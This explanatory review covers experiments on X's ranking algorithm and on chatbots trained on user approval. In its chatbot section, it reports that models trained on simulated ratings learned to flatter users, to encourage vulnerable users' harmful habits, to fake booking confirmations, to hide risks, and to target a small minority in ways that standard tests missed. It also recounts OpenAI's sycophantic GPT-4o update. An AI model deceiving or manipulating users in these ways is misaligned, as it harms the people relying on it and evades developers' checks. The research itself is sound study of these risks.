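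About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, and 89% of those were on their assigned feed. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This preserves the random assignment but probably makes the effects look somewhat smaller than they would with perfect compliance.

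People who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who did not (22.7% against 20.9%, *p* = 0.077). This could distort the results if, for instance, liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed were especially likely to leave. Gauthier and colleagues checked for this with Lee bounds, which remove the most extreme answers from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. Here that means removing about 2.3% of that group's answers. If answers follow a normal curve, this could change the average by at most about 0.055 standard deviations, less than half of the main effect reported below. The researchers also conclude that dropouts do not explain their results.

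### What the surveys measured

Both surveys measured party affiliation and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Only the second survey measured opinions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. On these three topics, the experiment can show that the groups differed at the end, but not how either group's opinions had changed since July. If the group with the algorithm ended up more conservative, its members may have moved to the right, or those who stayed on the chronological feed may have moved to the left.

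The table gives the main differences in percentage points. In the last column, a negative number would mean that switching the algorithm off had the opposite effect to switching it on.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Effect of switching on (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 0.9 |
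| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. That row gives an average score, so the 4.7 points do not mean that 4.7% of participants changed their priorities. None of the effects of switching the algorithmic feed off was statistically significant.

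The intervals for switching on are wide because only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. For answers about priorities and the Trump investigations, they range from less than one point to nearly twice the estimated effects. Because some differences may arise by chance when many outcomes are tested, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It was 0.12 standard deviations more conservative among people who switched the algorithm on (0.04 to 0.21). If scores follow a normal curve, a random person from that group would be more conservative than a random person who stayed on the chronological feed about 53% of the time.

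### No detectable change in partisanship

Switching the algorithm on had an effect of −0.004 standard deviations on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03, so an effect as large as the one on political attitudes is very unlikely. This measure is more precise than the others partly because the first survey recorded participants' earlier answers.

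It covers only 3,337 people, however, which is close to the number of Democrats and Republicans in the sample, so it probably leaves out most independents. This matters because the effect on attitudes seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly differed between the groups. The sample was too small to establish reliably that Democrats responded differently from the others.

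The content of the feeds doesn't easily explain why Democrats were less affected. The conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds was 9.3% with the algorithm and 5.4% without it, a larger difference than for Republicans and independents (54.2% and 52.4%). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who already lean towards conservative messages are more easily persuaded by them.

### Why switching off did not undo the shift

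Switching the algorithm on raised the index of attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not lower the index by a similar amount. The estimated change was a rise of 0.02, with an implied interval of −0.03 to 0.06. One significant result and one non-significant result don't by themselves prove that two effects differ in size, but a rough calculation that allows for the uncertainty in both estimates gives a *p* of about 0.004, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. If the researchers had ignored starting feeds and compared everyone assigned to the algorithm with everyone else, they would have found a difference of only about 0.02.

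Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among participants who shared their X usernames, those who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.31) and more conservative political activists (by 0.18, 0.05 to 0.32). Switching it off made no significant difference to the kinds of account people followed. A user who discovers an activist through "For you" and follows them will still see their posts in "Following" after switching the algorithm off.

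This would have a lasting effect on the information people see, and the study has direct evidence of it. The browser extension recorded both the algorithmic and chronological feeds, whichever one a person was using. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and probably about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed.

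The experiment can't show whether the attitudes themselves persist, because nobody in it was assigned to switch the algorithm on and then off again. Someone might keep a new opinion after the posts that prompted it have gone, or hold it only as long as similar posts keep arriving. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in Nature Asia's press release, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed". The people who switched the algorithm off were a different group from those who switched it on, and most of them had used it for an unknown length of time.

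Another, simpler explanation for that group is that the algorithm had never changed their views. People who chose a chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. The researchers also did not assign people to follow particular accounts, so some participants may have followed conservative activists because their views had already shifted.

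Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so many of the people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one in the experiment had probably used the ranked feed before. If the accounts people follow preserve the algorithm's influence, some of that influence should already have been present when the experiment began. The experiment therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm on in 2023, which may differ from the effect of using it for the first time.

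Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook altogether, which also cuts them off from the accounts they follow, but this comparison adds little. A 2018 experiment reduced a measure of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham (2023) points out that much of this reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The experiment also found no significant effect on either of its measures of affective polarisation. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

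### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Before the X study, the best-known experiments on feed ranking had found no political effects. During the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and a third, by Nyhan and colleagues (2023), reduced posts from like-minded sources. The changes lasted three months, but the surveys came after about a month and a half on average. Cunningham reports that all three effects on affective polarisation were below 0.03 standard deviations, with 95% intervals of about ±0.03. Removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations.

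Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like website with real videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they made the recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. Even strongly slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy attitudes, but people saw them only briefly.

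A more targeted change did affect polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved posts up or down if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, told Science Media Centre Spain that people felt colder towards the opposing party when the feed promoted such posts, and warmer when it demoted them. The change was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", and he compares this to three years of ordinary change in the United States.

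| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time before the survey | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order, no reshared posts, or fewer like-minded sources | About 6 weeks | Less than 0.03 standard deviations on affective polarisation |
| Imitation of YouTube | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Brief | Limited effect on policy attitudes |
| X, reranking, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved up or down | 10 days | About 2 degrees on affective polarisation |
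| X, algorithm on, 2023 | Chronological to algorithmic | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations on attitudes, none detected on affective polarisation |
| X, algorithm off, 2023 | Algorithmic to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |

### How the results could fit together

The X and Meta results conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues took the ranked feed away from Facebook and Instagram users who already had it and found no detectable political effect, and the same change had none on X. Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect when they switched the algorithm on for X users who had been doing without it, but nobody has published a matching experiment on Facebook or Instagram. Both studies surveyed people after a similar length of time, so duration doesn't explain the difference.

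The choice of questions may explain more of the difference between the studies. Neither study detected an effect on affective polarisation, and the shift on X appeared in opinions about current events and in priorities. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that such opinions change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Guess and colleagues also found no significant effect on polarisation over political issues, but measuring that is different from asking which issues people consider most urgent.

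Slow-moving identities can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party by two degrees in ten days. Cunningham cites a rise in American affective polarisation from about 25 to 50 points between 1978 and 2020, or 1.08 standard deviations. On that scale, two degrees is about 0.09 standard deviations, which the Meta experiments could have detected. The most likely reason for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile and anti-democratic posts, while switching to a chronological feed also changes much else, including the amount of news and entertainment. Some of those changes may cancel each other out.

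X also had much more political content to rearrange. In the Meta experiments, political content made up at most 14% of what the control groups saw. Using a language model, Gauthier and colleagues classified 47% of posts in X's chronological feeds and 50% in its algorithmic feeds as political. The definitions may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Cunningham adds that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the 2020 experiments began, which left less for them to remove.

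None of the experiments measured what would happen if a ranking algorithm disappeared for everyone, because participants' friends and the people who write posts kept their usual feeds. Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times the effects in the Meta experiments, which he considers compatible with social media having caused all of the growth in American polarisation. But even his higher multiplier gives 0.6 standard deviations (20 × 0.03), less than the 1.1 needed to account for that growth. Cunningham himself doubts that social media was the main cause, because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed and, from 1996 to 2012, rose most among the groups least likely to be online.

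These experiments also do not show that repetition caused any of the effects, because each change to the feed altered which topics, sources or arguments people saw. Someone who follows a political activist will probably see the same claims many times, but will also see new arguments and fewer objections.

### Criticism of the X study

Most outside experts have praised the design and questioned how much the results mean. The communication researcher Judith Möller, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, calls the effects small. She says they concern the importance and assessment of current issues, where media effects are common, rather than stable political values. She also takes the higher dropout among people who had to switch as a sign that switching was difficult or inconvenient. She calls the difference in dropout significant, although its *p* of 0.077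 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Möller is particularly concerned about news. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, so people who switched to it saw less professionally checked information as well as more conservative posts. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. If the loss of news caused part of the shift, a platform could reduce it by restoring news, without changing how it ranks conservative posts.

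Critics also disagree about what the conservative shift implies about X's intentions. Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political posts were conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feeds did have almost five times as many likes on average. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership isn't needed to explain the pattern. On Quattrociocchi's view, the same kind of algorithm could push opinion to the left in a country where left-wing posts attract more engagement.

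The experiment included only active American users, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among people who use X less. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether the influence grows or fades over years. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen of the Technical University of Dresden tells Stieler, in *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, that studying long-term effects would require much larger field experiments, with the platforms' cooperation or on independent platforms built for research.

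Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from one-off field experiments goes out of date because platforms change so fast. The X experiment ended about ten months before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts then rose by 138%, and that right-leaning accounts gained visibility relative to progressive ones. X has since replaced the ranking system that participants used in 2023, so the size and even the direction of the effect could be different today.

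## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A feed selects and ranks posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes each reply for the person asking, so training it on users' approval can change what the reply says. The best-known result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving them accurate answers or good advice.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

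OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which it rates the model's responses to a prompt using several reward signals and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The trained model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

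Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings appeal to developers because users provide them for free, while professional annotators must be paid. However, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives several reasons the ratings can mislead. People may reward answers that support their own views. They usually rate an answer before they experience its consequences, and they may not see everything the chatbot did.

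*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they want from AI. It also cites research in which people gave higher ratings to responses that agreed with them, even when those responses were no more truthful. As with political posts on Twitter, people's stated preferences differ from their behaviour.

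In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot for its opinion of a business plan with a serious flaw, and the chatbot can reply frankly or flatter them. One signal scores the quality of the reply and another scores users' approval, both from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total if quality counts 80% | Total if quality counts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
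| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank reply under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, even though the replies and the users' tastes are the same.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when approval is the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe, and repeated the following steps:

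1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, starting from situations that another language model has written.
2. A language model takes the user's part and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

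The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single ratings such as a thumbs-up. Many other methods need people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

The researchers chose four kinds of conversation where they expected problems. At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
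|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip or event | Good news, because they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To confirm bookings that did not exist, or to steer users away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Later replies, if they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
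| Political questions | Agreement with the opinion implied in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family learned it too. The chatbot learned these tactics even though the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

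Most people who ask for help with a harmful habit would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy-style conversations into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. Each conversation came with notes, like a chatbot's memory of earlier chats, that described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Only the vulnerable users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement.

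Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on average ratings can reward a chatbot for treating a small group of users badly while treating the rest well. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 7.92, and encouragement for everyone earns 2.14. A chatbot that encourages the vulnerable users and gives the others honest advice earns 8.02. An operator who watched average satisfaction would see an improvement of only 0.1 points over honest advice for everyone.

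The chatbot could learn whom to target even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. In another, the conversations started identically, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by how they responded. It made more mistakes in this variant, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these variants were vulnerable, and the researchers expect the error rates to change with that share.

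Standard tests often failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two published tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language on the trained models. The scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was exploitable. When only 2% were, the scores were no different from the original model's. A general test is less likely to contain the cues that trigger a chatbot's harmful replies when the chatbot targets those replies more narrowly.

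### How two remedies fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that it worked.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. To guide its judgements, they tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In one version, they used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In therapy-style and political conversations, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the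 filter let through.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users who are talked out of a trip may never find out that the booking tool had failed, whereas those given a false confirmation find out when they reach the airport.

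The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had it reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

### Whether simulated ratings are realistic enough

No real people gave ratings in these experiments, and some of the settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers had set up the simulation so that risky actions led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not how common it is. They argue that, given the 2% result, the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority of users.

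In a study by Wen and colleagues, training on feedback from real people made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In that kind of training, the model usually has no information about individual annotators, so it can't adapt to their particular weaknesses as it can to those of a user whose history it has.

The reply is a persuasive argument that exploitable users exist, but a weaker argument that a chatbot would learn to identify them in ordinary training. In the experiments, simulated users rated every response, and their ratings were the only reward. Real users rate responses only when they choose to, and developers combine those ratings with other signals. The experiments show a weakness of approval as a reward, but they can't be used to estimate how much manipulation a commercial chatbot learns.

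### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

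By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, as the second weighting does in the business plan example. The company's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

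OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. The episode therefore supports the claim that approval ratings can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the ratings.

Automated tests before the release looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that users liked for its flattery would have done well. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

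In response, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated tests and user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

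Sycophancy takes several forms, so researchers use several tests. Naveed and Fain ran some published tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model than GPT-4o. They tested it with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
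|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20 | 50 | 59 | 72 |
| Tells both sides of the same dispute that they are not at fault | 19 | 25 | 41 | 63 |
| Gives more positive feedback when users say they like the work | 65 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| Gives the correct answer after repeated challenges | 82 | 60 | 45 | 9 |
| Answers neutral knowledge questions correctly | 53 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

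By default, the model praised work that users said they liked about as readily as when it was instructed to be sycophantic, but it was much better at keeping to correct answers than when instructed. A single score would not show this difference. Accuracy on neutral questions was almost the same in every version, so an ordinary knowledge test would not detect sycophancy.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

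### What agreement does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and Llama-3 models, which are now several generations old.

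Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings on seven-point scales were with sycophantic replies than with critical ones, with 95% intervals.

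| Rating | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own dispute, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
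| Willingness to use the adviser again | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own disputes, but all were statistically significant. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies. Whether the replies were warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether people believed the reply came from a person or a machine made no significant difference either, although they rated advice more highly when they thought a person had written it.

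The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from sycophantic replies making people more self-righteous, from critical replies making them more contrite, or from both.

In other research, a chatbot's agreement has made people more confident without making them more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot had this effect, much as showing people only evidence that fitted their guess did. For example, someone who suspects that a rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any number, learns little from seeing more even numbers. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices technical problems to solve, and a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more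 of their mistaken beliefs than a highly sycophantic one.

When a chatbot tends to agree with its users, its agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true and asks a chatbot that agrees with 90% of users' true claims and 60% of their false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chatbot's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%. A user who mistook the chatbot for an independent source that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 80%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic became confident in false beliefs much less often than users who didn't, but sycophancy still increased the risk.

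### Compared with no chatbot at all

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot can still improve people's decisions. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten choices from a set of 30, on matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy. For each choice, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to a default chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

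The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it reduced the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. Accuracy on questions with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap. It probably narrowed because the replies also contained facts and objections that people had not considered.

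Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit, and the resulting gap did not differ significantly from the one without a chatbot. Sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial leanings, but the information in the default chatbot's replies outweighed this effect. The finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who compared endorsement with criticism and studied personal disputes, where a chatbot receives only one side's account and has fewer facts to offer. Conlon and Schwardmann also mention research by Rathje and colleagues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues, while deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

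The experiments also suggest that people want only so much flattery. Participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the versions of GPT-5.4-mini described above. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default.

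People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the default, though the overall test for differences in confidence was not quite significant after correction (*p* = 0.056). In a separate study with 198 people, the version that gave feedback on their emails made no detectable difference to the quality of the final text.

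Training on average approval might therefore push a chatbot towards the moderate sycophancy that is already common, and not much further. The accuracy-first version may have lost approval through its tone as well as its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. If so, a developer might recover some of that approval by making an accurate chatbot more tactful. However, average ratings can miss harm to small groups. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation could treat 2% of users very badly while its average rating rose.

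### Claims that a chatbot repeats

Chatbots often restate what a user has just told them, and one with a memory can bring up the same claim weeks later. This is gist repetition, so it could produce the illusory truth effect even if the chatbot offers no new evidence. Ye and colleagues note that the effect seems to appear regardless of where the information comes from, which suggests that it also appears when the source is a chatbot.

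No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a claim more because a chatbot has repeated it. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines a similar question, whether people believe a disinformation campaign's claims more after AI has reworded its messages, but it does not study conversations. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests repetition on language models standing in for social media users, so it is not evidence about people.

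The results on trivia and headlines suggest that repetition by a chatbot could have a larger or smaller effect than usual. A chatbot that agrees with a claim also gives the user a cue that it is true, and the effect was larger in the pooled studies that included such cues. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is already judging its accuracy, and judging accuracy largely removed the effect when people were tested soon afterwards. People who mention a claim in passing while asking for help with something else may be more susceptible.

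## Which shifts in belief and preference come easily, and why

Some shifts come easily to people but do nothing for a system that learns from their behaviour. Others would raise its reward but rarely happen. Three conditions help to separate the cases:

1. how much one exposure changes a person
2. whether the change raises the recorded reward within the period that training takes into account
3. whether the change lasts

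Suppose that showing an unfamiliar kind of post lowers the chance of a click now by 3 percentage points but raises the chance of a click on the next post by 1 point, and that this gain shrinks by a fifth with each further post. The gains add up to 2.4 points over three posts and 4.5 points over ten, so they outweigh the initial loss if training counts clicks on the next ten posts, but not if it counts only the next three. If the initial gain were half a point, the total gain would never exceed 2.5 points, so it would not outweigh the loss however many posts were counted. The same would be true if the initial gain were 1 point but disappeared after two posts.

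A system can also cause a shift without giving up any engagement, when the content that changes people is already the content they are most likely to click. Even a myopic recommender will then cause the shift, as in the example of the two claims.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the conditions to the main cases. "Measured" means measured in people. The figures for belief come from Ye and colleagues and Henderson and colleagues, those for simulated tastes from Carroll and colleagues, and those for X from Gauthier and colleagues. Sguerra and colleagues supplied the listening records, and Cheng and colleagues ran the chatbot conversations.

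| Shift | Size | Effect on the reward | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a repeated claim | 0.37 standard deviations after one earlier showing (measured) | Slightly more willingness to share (measured), so perhaps more shares (inferred) | About a fifth remains after a month (measured) |
| Interest in a new song | Chance of a play rises by half a percentage point up to the twelfth encounter (measured) | Plays are themselves engagement (measured) | Boredom reverses it by the fortieth encounter (measured) |
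| Taste of simulated users | Large over a single run (simulated) | 31% more engagement with a long horizon than with a myopic one (simulated) | Until the end of the run (simulated) |
| Views on policy and current events on X | 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks (measured) | Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations (measured), but the new views may not be the reason | Newly followed accounts may preserve it (inferred) |
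| Partisanship on X | None detected after seven weeks (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feeling in the right after talking to a chatbot | 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a critical chatbot (measured) | Better ratings for the reply (measured) | Unknown |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because one row covers a single showing and another covers seven weeks of using a feed. Only the row on new songs is based entirely on measurements of people, and we can't tell from those records whether repetition caused the changes.

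### Approval counts at once

A user who likes a flattering answer can press thumbs-up within seconds, and if the developer trains on such ratings, the rating becomes part of the reward. The user doesn't have to change. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the way users rated replies stayed fixed while the chatbot learned which replies they would reward.

This may be why a long horizon mattered less for the chatbot than for the simulated recommender. Carroll and colleagues' recommender had to shift users' preferences first and gain engagement later, whereas the chatbot needed only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, because other researchers had suggested that manipulation would be worst with long horizons, but they saw no significant increase in manipulation. They attribute this to unstable training, so better training methods might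 give a different result.

Belief affects a feed's reward only if it changes what people do. Repetition makes people slightly more willing to share some statements, but nobody has shown that people click more on what they believe. *Easy to Understand, Easy to See* (2026) links processing fluency to which news headlines people select. If repetition makes a headline easier to process, people may click on it more, and a feed could learn to repeat it even if nobody believed it more.

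### Many claims a few times each

Belief rises most at the second encounter and much less at each later one. In the second experiment by Hassan and Barber, one earlier showing raised a statement's rating by 0.62 points, and nine raised it by 1.14. Showing nine different statements once each would therefore add about 5.6 points in total, roughly five times as much as showing one statement nine times.

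People also get bored and respond less to an item they have seen too often, so a feed that avoids tiring its users will tend to show them many items a few times each. Repetition has its largest total effect on belief when it is spread out this way, so the feed could produce that effect without being rewarded for changing beliefs. This is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it on a working platform.

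### Open questions and settled loyalties

Repetition has the most visible effect on claims that people are unsure about. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that ratings changed most near the middle of the scale and little or not at all at the ends. They argue that repetition strengthens people's internal sense of truth equally for all statements, but that the rating scale hides this at the extremes.

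If repetition multiplied the odds that someone calls a claim true by 1.65, acceptance of a claim that 50% of people believe would rise to 62%. The same multiplier would raise acceptance from 2% to only 3.3%, a change that a survey would easily miss. Fazio and colleagues conclude that even implausible falsehoods may slowly become more plausible with repetition.

The X experiment partly fits this pattern. Participants' policy priorities shifted, but there was no detectable change in their partisanship. Many people probably have no settled view on whether inflation matters more than health care, while most partisans know which party they support.

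Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, and agreement with what a person already thinks may matter as much. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the effect on views of the Trump investigations was strongest among his more loyal supporters, who were presumably not the most uncertain.

### Shifts that renew themselves

The effect of seeing a claim once fades over weeks, but following an account takes one click and can bring new posts every day. Among X users who shared their usernames, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

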